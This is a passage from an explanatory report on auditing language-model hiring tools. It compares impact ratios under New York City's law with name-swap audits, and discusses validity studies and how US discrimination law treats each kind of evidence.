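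The scoring-rate version assumes a cut-off at the median score, so auditors don't need to know each employer's actual cut-off. For the two bell curves above, it always gives 0.54, although the ratio of actual selection rates would be 0.92 if the employer advanced nearly everyone and 0.20 if it advanced only the very best. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

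The audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. Employers may pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives the auditor data on more applicants, but it can conceal low ratios for particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data from another source. The department has not defined that term or set standards for test data, but the employer must explain how the auditor obtained the test data. The department bars auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex.

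The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure could help someone sue under them.

### What employers have published

Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails,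 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These clients may have a financial reason not to publish, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, although nobody knows by how much.

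Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors.

Gerchick and colleagues found less favourable results in a larger collection of 116 audits from 31 organisations, which included every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Every low ratio involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

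Much of the contrast between this result and Wright's nine low ratios in 386 comes from counting audits instead of individual ratios. A full audit covers 23 categories (two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations), so it has many chances to include a low ratio. If about 2.3% of ratios were low and these were spread randomly across audits, roughly four in ten audits would contain at least one. Low ratios aren't spread randomly, however, and the two studies used different samples.

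Some of the ratios are weak evidence of how the tools treat applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. One vendor's dashboard marked every result green based only on test data. Many auditors also did not follow the formula. In 54% of audits, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate.

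Other audits were hard to interpret because they pooled data from several employers. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses, so a job applicant reading one employer's audit could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which made even correctly calculated ratios uncertain.

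### Enforcement, and the rules in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

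The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and review audits more carefully, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The 32 companies had all come to researchers' attention because they had published audits. The comparison left out employers that published nothing, so the 17 potential problems are little guide to how many employers ignore the law altogether.

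The calculations do not appear to have changed in 2026. In late August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page mentioned no amendment to the law or the rule. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in a review of state and local developments that month, described the New York law as in effect since July 2023 and focused on the gaps in enforcement. They reported a new Illinois law that has, since 1 January 2026, prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it.

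### An impact-ratio audit of language models

Most published New York audits concern commercial tools and reveal little about what is inside them. In July 2025, the hiring-software company Eightfold published *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kind of calculation to compare nine named general-purpose language models with Match Score, Eightfold's own product. All four authors worked for Eightfold, so the company was judging its product against possible competitors. The paper's limitations section does not mention the company's interest in the result.

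The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, drawn from a dataset Eightfold had assembled for a bias audit. The candidates had reported their own race, sex or both. Each general-purpose model received a résumé, a job description and a prompt with criteria such as relevant experience and skills, and returned a score. These models received no examples or further training, whereas Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data.

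The researchers turned scores into decisions by using the median as a cutoff, citing Gaebler and colleagues for the method. They calculated a separate median for each model and counted every candidate at or above it as selected, whereas New York's rule counts only those above it. Many candidates can share the median score, so including them allowed selection rates to vary widely between models. Match Score and GPT-4o each selected well over half of the candidates in every racial group, while Llama 4 Maverick selected fewer than half in some.

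Eightfold's Match Score had a lowest impact ratio of 0.957 across racial groups. Among the general-purpose models, DeepSeek R1 did best at 0.809, and the other eight ranged from 0.640 for o3-mini to 0.786 for o4-mini. The gaps between men and women were smaller than the racial gaps for the general-purpose models, but slightly larger for Match Score. The lower of the two ratios for men and women was 0.933 for Match Score and ranged from 0.850 to 0.997 for the general-purpose models. GPT-4o had the highest, which was better than Match Score's.

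The paper gives full results by race for three of the systems. Each cell shows the share of candidates selected, followed by the impact ratio.

| Group | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 66.2% (1.000) | 76.6% (1.000) | 64.3% (0.957) |
| Black | 53.7% (0.810) | 65.9% (0.860) | 66.3% (0.988) |
| Hispanic | 46.7% (0.705) | 71.7% (0.936) | 66.9% (0.996) |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 46.2% (0.698) | 59.3% (0.774) | 66.9% (0.996) |
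| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 52.1% (0.787) | 64.4% (0.841) | 66.9% (0.996) |
| Two or more races | 54.4% (0.821) | 69.0% (0.900) | 67.2% (1.000) |
| White | 56.9% (0.859) | 68.5% (0.895) | 66.4% (0.989) |

Both general-purpose models selected Asian candidates most often, which lowers the ratio of every other group, including white candidates. Compared with white candidates alone, Black candidates have a ratio of 0.96 with GPT-4o and 0.94 with Llama. The headline figure of 0.774 for GPT-4o compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates, not Black candidates with white candidates, which is the comparison most name-swap audits make.

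The choice of cut-off may also explain part of Llama's poor result. As the bell-curve example showed, ratios tend to fall as a tool becomes more selective, and Llama selected fewer candidates than the other two. Selectivity cannot explain why Match Score did better than GPT-4o on race, since GPT-4o selected a similar or larger share of most groups.

Match Score was also more accurate at predicting success, measured in the study as going on to an on-site interview, an offer or a job. It scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the other models. But it is unclear from the paper whether recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions. If they had, the ratings may have influenced the outcomes used to test their accuracy.

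Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias inherent in the language models. Impact ratios alone can't establish that, because candidates from different groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. Comparing the systems gives stronger evidence, because they all rated the same candidates for the same jobs. The comparison shows that the size of the disparity depended on the system as well as on who applied. Names didn't contribute to the disparity, because Eightfold's software removed them, along with locations and contact details, before any model read a résumé.

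## Why the two audits can disagree about the same system

Eight of the nine general-purpose models in Eightfold's test had a racial impact ratio below 0.8, although none of them saw an applicant's name. A name-swap audit of the same setup would have found no name effect. Both results would be correct, because the impact ratio reflects the whole gap in selection rates, while a name swap measures only the part caused by names.

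### Splitting the gap

The screening agent's decision on an application, *D*(name, content), is 1 for "advance" and 0 for "reject". The content, *X*, is everything on the application except the name. E[… | A] means the average over group A's applicants. If every applicant has a name typical of their group, group A's selection rate is E[*D*(A, *X*) | A] and group B's is E[*D*(B, *X*) | B].

Now suppose the agent screens group A's applicants again under names typical of group B. Their selection rate becomes E[*D*(B, *X*) | A]. Subtracting this rate from the gap and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the gap in two:

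E[*D*(A, *X*) | A] − E[*D*(B, *X*) | B] = E[*D*(A, *X*) − *D*(B, *X*) | A] + (E[*D*(B, *X*) | A] − E[*D*(B, *X*) | B])

The first term on the right is the name effect among group A's applicants. The term in brackets is the content term, which compares the two groups' applications as if all of them carried group B names. The equation is plain arithmetic, so it holds for any screening agent.

A name-swap audit estimates the name effect, while an impact ratio depends on the sum of both terms. Here are two invented systems for which the audits disagree:

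| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's applicants, own names | 40% | 40% |
| Group A's applicants, group B names | 39% | 45% |
| Group B's applicants, group A names | 31% | 35% |
| Group B's applicants, own names | 30% | 40% |
| Group B's impact ratio | 0.75 | 1.00 |

System 1's impact ratio falls below the four-fifths line. Renaming group B's applicants raises their selection rate only from 30% to 31%, which would still leave the ratio at 0.78. The name effect accounts for one percentage point of the gap in selection rates and the content term for the other nine, so hiding the names would remove a tenth of the gap.

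System 2 has an impact ratio of 1 and a name effect of five percentage points. The model favours group B names, but it favours the content of group A's applications by the same amount, so the two groups advance at the same rate. An auditor who only counted selections would find no disparity, yet five more of every 100 group A applicants would have advanced under a group B name. A name effect in this direction is realistic, since seven of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black-coded names.

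The split between the name effect and the content term can depend on whose applications the auditor renames. Suppose the selection rate for group A's applicants in System 1 fell to 37% under group B names, and the other three rates stayed the same. The name effect would then be three points among group A's applicants, with a content term of seven, and one point among group B's, with a content term of nine. This could happen if more of group A's applicants were close to the cut-off, where a small change in score can change the decision. An audit that uses invented résumés measures the name effect on those résumés rather than on either group's applications. To compare the two audits directly, an auditor should swap names on the same applications used to calculate the impact ratio.

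### What the content term contains

Part of the content term, though not necessarily all of it, may be a difference in merit. One group's applicants may have more relevant experience or hold a licence that the job requires.

The content term also includes every proxy that raises or lowers the model's score. A model might mark down a women's college, a dialect or a gap in employment. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* showed that style can matter too. If one group's applicants more often write in a style the model scores higher, they will advance more often than equally skilled applicants from other groups.

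Finally, the impact ratio depends on who applied. Suppose 100 people from group B apply and 40 advance, the same rate as in group A. The employer then advertises more widely and attracts another 100 applicants from group B, many of them less experienced, of whom 20 advance. Group B now has 60 people in the next round instead of 40, but its selection rate has dropped from 40% to 30% and its impact ratio from 1.00 to 0.75. An employer that discouraged all but the strongest members of group B from applying would raise its ratio. For this reason, the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) recommends looking at a group's share of the applicants and how its members fare later on, as well as selection rates.

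Sorting a résumé's contents into merit and proxies is difficult. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) labelled some features as protected or as close proxies and others, such as education and weekly working hours, as merit. He then neutralised the protected and proxy features and rescored each case. When he corrected the decisions that changed, the impact ratio rose considerably, but a gap remained because the merit features also correlated with group membership. The data came from a census and a criminal-risk tool, and the study did not involve a language model, but an auditor of résumés would face the same difficulty.

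### Direct and systemic discrimination

Economists use a similar equation to study discrimination that builds up over several decisions. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) distinguish the effect of a person's group on a decision from the effect of discrimination the person met elsewhere. They call the first effect direct discrimination, and a name swap tests for it. It occurs when a decision-maker treats two people from different groups differently even though everything else the decision-maker can see about them is the same.

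Total discrimination, in their terms, is the difference in outcomes between members of two groups who are equally qualified. Systemic discrimination is what remains of it after subtracting the average direct discrimination:

total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The amount of total discrimination depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers have to choose a definition and state it. If two applicants are equally qualified only when their applications match in every respect but the name, total discrimination equals direct discrimination, and the whole content term counts as legitimate. If all applicants are treated as equally qualified, total discrimination is the full gap in selection rates, and the whole content term counts as systemic. Defining qualification as the ability to do the job makes part of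 the content term legitimate and part systemic. People who disagree about whether a low impact ratio is evidence of discrimination often do so because they define "equally qualified" differently.

Bohren and colleagues give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied to Black and white workers alike, so someone who compared workers with the same schooling would have found no discrimination. But the diploma had no bearing on whether a person could do the jobs, and Black workers were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools. The rule therefore put Black workers at a disadvantage compared with white workers who were equally able to do the jobs. A language model that rewards an irrelevant credential could have the same effect even if its scores don't change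 when the names are swapped.

Two experiments show how large the systemic part can be. In the first, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms. Among applicants with no work experience, those with white names received callbacks 13 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was only 4 points. Having a previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points overall. White applicants had a better chance of getting a first job, so they would more often have experience when they applied for a second. The researchers combined these results with data on local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers. They estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round came from discrimination in the first, and a correspondence study of the second round alone would have missed that half.

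The second experiment used a language model. The researchers had it write recommendation letters for the same fictitious résumés under men's and women's names, and the letters differed in their wording. They then showed hiring managers three sets of applications:

| Set | Name on the application | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Man |
| 2 | Woman | Man |
| 3 | Woman | Woman |

Comparing sets 1 and 2 gives the name effect, which was too small to be statistically significant. Comparing sets 1 and 3 gives the total difference: the managers assigned the men a 21% higher wage and were substantially more likely to hire them. Nearly all of this difference came from the letters. Set 2 corresponds to the renamed applicants in the equation above, with one group's content under the other group's names. An auditor could use the same design to measure how much one part of the application,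 such as a letter or a machine-written summary, adds to the content term.

### From a shift in scores to an impact ratio

Name-swap studies that use scores often report the name effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. An employer that wants to know what such an effect does to its impact ratio has to convert it. Suppose both groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that a name effect lowers group B's scores by *d* standard deviations. If the cut-off is *t* standard deviations above group A's average, then

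impact ratio = [1 − Φ(*t* + *d*)] / [1 − Φ(*t*)]

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. If the employer selects half of group A, *t* is 0. With a shift of 0.05, group B's selection rate is 1 − Φ(0.05), or 48.0%, and dividing by 50% gives a ratio of 0.96. Other cases work the same way:

| Shift in scores | Half of group A selected | Top 10% selected | Top 1% selected |
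|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

A name-swap audit with enough applications could detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations with high confidence, but a shift that small leaves the impact ratio above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 in all three columns. The ratio falls to 0.8 when the shift is about 0.25 if the employer selects half of group A, 0.12 if it selects the top 10%, and 0.08 if it selects the top 1%. A ratio above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a system ignores names. The largest racial name effect that Gao and colleagues found was 3.01 percentage points, in a model that advanced 42% of candidates. That effect alone would produce a ratio of about 0.93.

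As the employer becomes more selective, the same shift produces a smaller gap in selection rates, measured in percentage points, but the impact ratio falls further below 1. For a shift of 0.05, the gap is 2.0 points when half of group A advances, 0.8 points when only the top 10% does and 0.1 points when only the top 1% does. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether a higher cut-off had helped if one used the difference and the other used the ratio.

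Real scores are less tidy. A scale from 1 to 5 has only a few possible cut-offs, and a small shift matters only if it moves some applicants from one grade to the next. The table gives approximate sizes, so an auditor who has the real scores should count the actual decisions.

### Both audits on one pool of applicants

In their Texas study, Gaebler and colleagues ran both audits on the same real applications. They obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic. They had no self-reported data on race or sex, so they judged both from the videos and used these judgements only for the impact ratios.

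The researchers began with the impact ratios of one model, GPT-3.5, which changed direction with the cut-off, as described earlier. Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Only about 5% of applicants scored below 3, so a cut-off of 3 let nearly everyone through and the ratios had to be close to 1. About 23% of applicants reached a cut-off of 5, so the ratios there depended on few people. The pool had about 80 Hispanic applicants, of whom about 18 would have received a 5 at the average rate, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio by about 0.05. They concluded that they could not tell from the ratios whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications.

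The researchers designed the name-swap audit to separate these explanations. They made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white with male or female. They drew the names from North Carolina voter records, with 20 pairs of first and last names per group. They also changed pronouns and titles, and removed mentions of a spouse, children or the applicant's race. A historically Black college or a women's college could have contradicted the new name, so they replaced every applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. As a check, they asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

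The eight models in the first version of the study generally rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white applicants. The racial differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the written summary, withheld the interviews, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. It also held when they replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia to check whether the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

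Gaebler, Goel and colleagues later extended the test to 11 models in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) and again found slight advantages for women and non-white candidates. The article's *Supplemental Material* reports differences in selection rates of a few percentage points, with the largest at the highest cut-offs.

In the impact-ratio audit of GPT-3.5, white applicants advanced more often than Black and Hispanic applicants when the cut-off was 4. In the name-swap audit, however, the model gave the same applications slightly higher ratings, on average, under Black and Hispanic names. If both results are right, the content term must have favoured white applicants by more than the whole gap, and the name effect must have offset part of that advantage. With a cut-off of 5, the ratios and the name effect agreed in direction. The ratios are too imprecise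 to support much more than that. The name effect is easier to estimate because the name-swap audit compares each application with other versions of itself, so differences between applicants cancel out.

The researchers also had the models rate redacted applications, without names, pronouns, titles, colleges or other obvious signs of race and sex. Such a system passes a name-swap audit automatically, but the impact ratios for these applicants barely changed. According to the *Supplemental Material*, almost all of the 11 models had ratios that could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, with or without redaction. One old model, Claude Instant, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant its top rating, so its ratio at that cut-off was zero. Some of these low ratios probably arose by chance, since each model had three cut-offs and the pool was small.

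This is what the equation predicts when the name effect is small, but it doesn't show what made up the content term. Gaebler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to guess each applicant's race and sex from the text, and it did about as well with the redacted applications as with the originals. A language model could therefore have picked up the same clues and responded to them, but this result doesn't show that it did. *Beyond the Name* (2026) also found that models can infer ethnic background from de-identified résumés, but detected no effect on the models' screening decisions. The Texas gaps may have come from such clues or from real differences in experience and interview answers. Deciding between these explanations would have required a measure of who would teach well, which the Texas study did not have.

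The 11 models are now out of date, but the method would work with any newer model and any employer's applications, as long as the auditor can remove or change the signs of group membership in the applications.

### Is the gap only a difference in qualifications?

An employer whose system passes a name-swap audit but fails the four-fifths rule may be right that the model ignores names. But that doesn't show that group B advances less often because its applicants are less qualified, as the employer might argue in its defence.

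Consider System 1 again, with 100 applicants in each group. Suppose that 50 of group A's applicants and 40 of group B's would do the job well. To set the name effect aside, give everyone a group A name:

| | Able applicants who advance | Other applicants who advance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35 of 50 (70%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 |
| Group B | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 31 |

If able applicants from group B advanced at the same 70% rate as those from group A, 28 of them would get through, bringing group B's total to 34. Six of the nine points in the content term therefore come from group B having fewer able applicants. The other three come from the model advancing able applicants from group B at a lower rate, perhaps because of their college or writing style. With the one-point name effect included, the full gap is ten points, and the employer's defence accounts for six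 of them. Neither audit could produce that figure, because neither measures who is able to do the job.

The employer needs evidence of validity, meaning that the scores reflect what the job requires. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accepts three kinds. Criterion validity means that scores predict a meaningful outcome at work, such as sales. Content validity means that the test resembles the job, as a coding interview does for a programmer. Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying trait that good performance requires, such as leadership.

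How valid a model looks depends heavily on the outcome used to judge it. In Eightfold's study, recruiters had decided which candidates counted as successful, so a model that copied the recruiters' prejudices would have looked more valid.

Neither the name effect nor the impact ratio measures validity. An employer that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass both audits, with a name effect of zero and, given enough applicants, a ratio of about 1, even though its selections had nothing to do with qualifications. Adding random error to an accurate score also moves the ratio toward 1. Suppose group B's true qualifications are half a standard deviation lower on average, and the employer selects half of group A. A perfectly accurate score would give a ratio of 0.62. If random error contributed as much to the differences between applicants' scores as their qualifications did, the ratio would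 rise to 0.72, so the less accurate score would get the better audit result. Random error alone therefore cannot explain a low ratio, which requires a real difference between the groups or errors that affect one group more than the other.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested how well models recognise the better candidate. Real hiring data rarely contains a correct answer, so they built pairs of résumés that had one. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write a résumé that met each job's requirements. Then they made a weaker version by deleting one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. The model under test could choose either résumé or decline to choose. These are the shares of pairs in which six of the nine models chose the better candidate, using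 résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

The stronger models nearly always recognised a large difference but missed a small one in about one in six pairs. Most mistakes were failures to choose. For the typical model, only 7% of errors were choices of the weaker candidate, although for Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 65%. A screening agent that has to fill a shortlist can't abstain, so some of those failures to choose would become wrong decisions. Small differences probably matter most in practice, since many applicants for a competitive job have similar qualifications. The newest models tested date from 2025, and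 later ones may do better.

The employer's defence depends more on whether the mistakes fall evenly on different groups. Castleman and colleagues gave some candidates names or awards that signalled a Black or white man or woman. When one candidate was clearly better, the models overrated weaker candidates from all four groups at similar rates. This doesn't support the idea that the models misjudge Black or female applicants in particular, so it helps the employer somewhat.

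The results were less even when the two candidates had the same qualifications. With explicit signals, such as an award from a professional association for Black engineers, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of the relevant pairs and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. When forced to choose, the models selected white men least often overall. GPT-5 was an exception, with negligible differences between groups. A model could be good at spotting qualifications without being even-handed, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the nine at recognising the stronger candidate but still selected equally qualified groups at unequal rates. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96% of equal pairs but found the better candidate in only 72% of unequal ones.

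These tests use cleaner material than any employer has. When the researchers repeated the exercise with anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The pairs also differed only in ways the researchers had planned. Groups of real applicants may differ in schooling, phrasing, career breaks and much else at once, and a model that handles the planned differences well may still respond badly to these.

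The employer's own settings also matter. Roy and colleagues found little or no name effect in four recent models, including for Indian surnames associated with caste. They argue that readiness for use should be judged for the whole configured system, including its prompt, rules and answer format, rather than for the model alone. An employer therefore can't use a test of the same model in another set-up as evidence that its own system is valid.

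The most direct test would compare the scores that applicants from each group received with how well they perform at work. An employer can do this only for the people it hired, because it has no record of how the applicants it rejected, who are the people a low impact ratio concerns, would have performed.

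## What each result can show under discrimination law

In a US discrimination case, a name effect is mainly evidence of disparate treatment, while a low impact ratio can be the first step in a disparate-impact claim. Neither result proves a violation by itself.

### Is a name effect disparate treatment?

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" "because of" that person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts generally take "because of" to mean that the outcome would have been different if the trait had been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained this test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A name-swap audit does nearly the same thing, but it changes a signal of race or sex rather than the trait itself.

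Suppose a model rejects an application under a Black-sounding name and advances it under a white-sounding one, and reruns confirm that the difference isn't chance. Some would call this disparate treatment even if nobody intended it, because the employer let the model decide, the applicant's apparent race changed the decision, and the words "because of" don't refer to anyone's state of mind. If a recruiter had rejected the applicant for the same reason, the employer could not escape liability because its directors didn't know.

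The opposing argument is that disparate treatment means intentional discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, describes Title VII as a "motive-based exception" to an employer's freedom to hire and fire. An employer may not know that its model responds to names, and software has no motive in the ordinary sense. On this view, an unintended name effect belongs under disparate impact. The applicant might lose little in principle, since no employer could defend a preference for certain names as job-related, but would in practice be relying on a theory that the federal government has stopped enforcing.

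The case for disparate treatment is stronger if an employer learns from a name-swap audit that its model prefers one group's names and keeps using the model unchanged. A court might infer intent from that, but an employer can know about an effect without wanting it. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has asked whether a decision-maker chose a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group.

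White applicants and men can bring these claims too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally. Most of the significant racial name effects that Gao and colleagues found favoured Black-coded names, and in those cases the applicants with a possible claim would be white.

A name effect is also an average across many applications, so it may not describe what happened to a single plaintiff. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap in Gao's study, rejected roughly 14,300 applications under white-coded names and advanced 2,183 of them (about 15%) under Black-coded names, according to the published counts. It rejected roughly 13,600 under Black-coded names and advanced 1,460 of those (about 11%) under white-coded names. A white applicant rejected by this model could not prove much with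 these figures alone, because about 85% of the applications it rejected under white-coded names were also rejected under Black-coded names. Rerunning that person's own application several times under different names would provide better evidence. The average is more useful for a claim that an employer has a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, where courts accept statistics alongside other evidence, such as the experiences of individual applicants.

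### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. An impact ratio with a significance test is the natural evidence, but it must measure the challenged practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had not identified which hiring practices caused the imbalance. A ratio for a whole hiring process has the same weakness. A ratio for the screening agent's step alone, calculated from the applicants it screened, comes much closer to meeting the requirement.

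The ratio should usually describe a single job as well. Across all jobs in the pymetrics data, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after they corrected for the number of tests. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. The software scored people on online games, so a name-swap audit would have had no names to change.

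The employer can reply that differences between the applicants caused the gap. A name-swap audit may help the plaintiff answer this, because a name effect is a disparity that the system itself creates. But the name effect may explain only a small part of the gap, as it did for the invented System 1. A name effect of zero doesn't defeat the claim, because disparate impact concerns neutral practices. The diploma rule in *Griggs*, for example, would have shown no name effect.

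If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Neither audit helps with this step, which depends on evidence of validity. The Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal rules that contain the four-fifths rule, require employers to document that evidence in detail. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items for criterion validity, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity.

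The Office considers these demands unlawful. It argues that an employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and that courts should presume ordinary selection procedures are job-related. Which standard applies could decide many cases about screening agents. A model that compares résumés with a job description would probably meet the Office's standard without any study of whether its scores predict good work, but an employer without such a study would struggle to defend the model under the Guidelines.

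Even if the employer justifies the practice, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The most useful evidence for this is a comparison of several systems' impact ratios and accuracy on the same applicants, as in Eightfold's study. A plaintiff who relied on that study would have to address the vendor's interest in the result and the cost of switching. In the Office's view, an alternative that costs more is not equally effective, and the plaintiff loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

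A name-swap audit can show which alternatives are worth trying. If the name effect is large, hiding names might raise the impact ratio. If the effect is close to zero, as with the Texas teachers, hiding names will do almost nothing, and the plaintiff has to look for a different prompt, criterion or cut-off. Testing those changes requires access to the system, which the employer or vendor controls.

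### Why an employer can't simply adjust the scores

An employer with a low ratio could fix it in a minute by adding points to one group's scores. Take the ten applicants from the first example, five in each group. The employer has six interview places and gives them to the highest scorers, first on the original scores and then after adding eight points to everyone in group B:

| | Original scores | Eight points added to group B |
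|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants who advance | 88, 81, 76, 71 | 88, 81, 76 |
| Group B applicants who advance | 84, 74 | 92, 82, 77 |
| Group B's impact ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The group A applicant who scored 71 has lost a place to a group B applicant whose original score was 69. If the first applicant had been in group B, they would have had 79 points and an interview. The employer has fixed the impact ratio by making decisions depend on group membership, this time deliberately, which is disparate treatment. A name-swap audit might miss this if the adjustment uses the race that applicants enter on a form, because changing the name would not change that entry.

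Congress banned this kind of correction in 1991. The section of the U.S. Code that sets out disparate impact also prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A language model's rating of a résumé may not count as such a test, but the general ban on disparate treatment would probably prohibit the correction anyway.

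An employer that discards the scores also risks liability. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for using the results. A ratio below 0.8 does not meet that standard on its own, since the employer might still be able to justify the exam.

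Changing the system for everyone is safer, but lawyers disagree about how much safer. *Ricci* left employers free to consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer could therefore drop an irrelevant criterion from the prompt and score all applicants the new way. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that tries five prompts and picks the one with the highest impact ratio could be breaking the law. Yet the third step of a disparate-impact claim can make an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. An employer is safest when it can give a reason for the change unrelated to the ratio, such as evidence that the new prompt picks better candidates.

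### Federal enforcement since 2025

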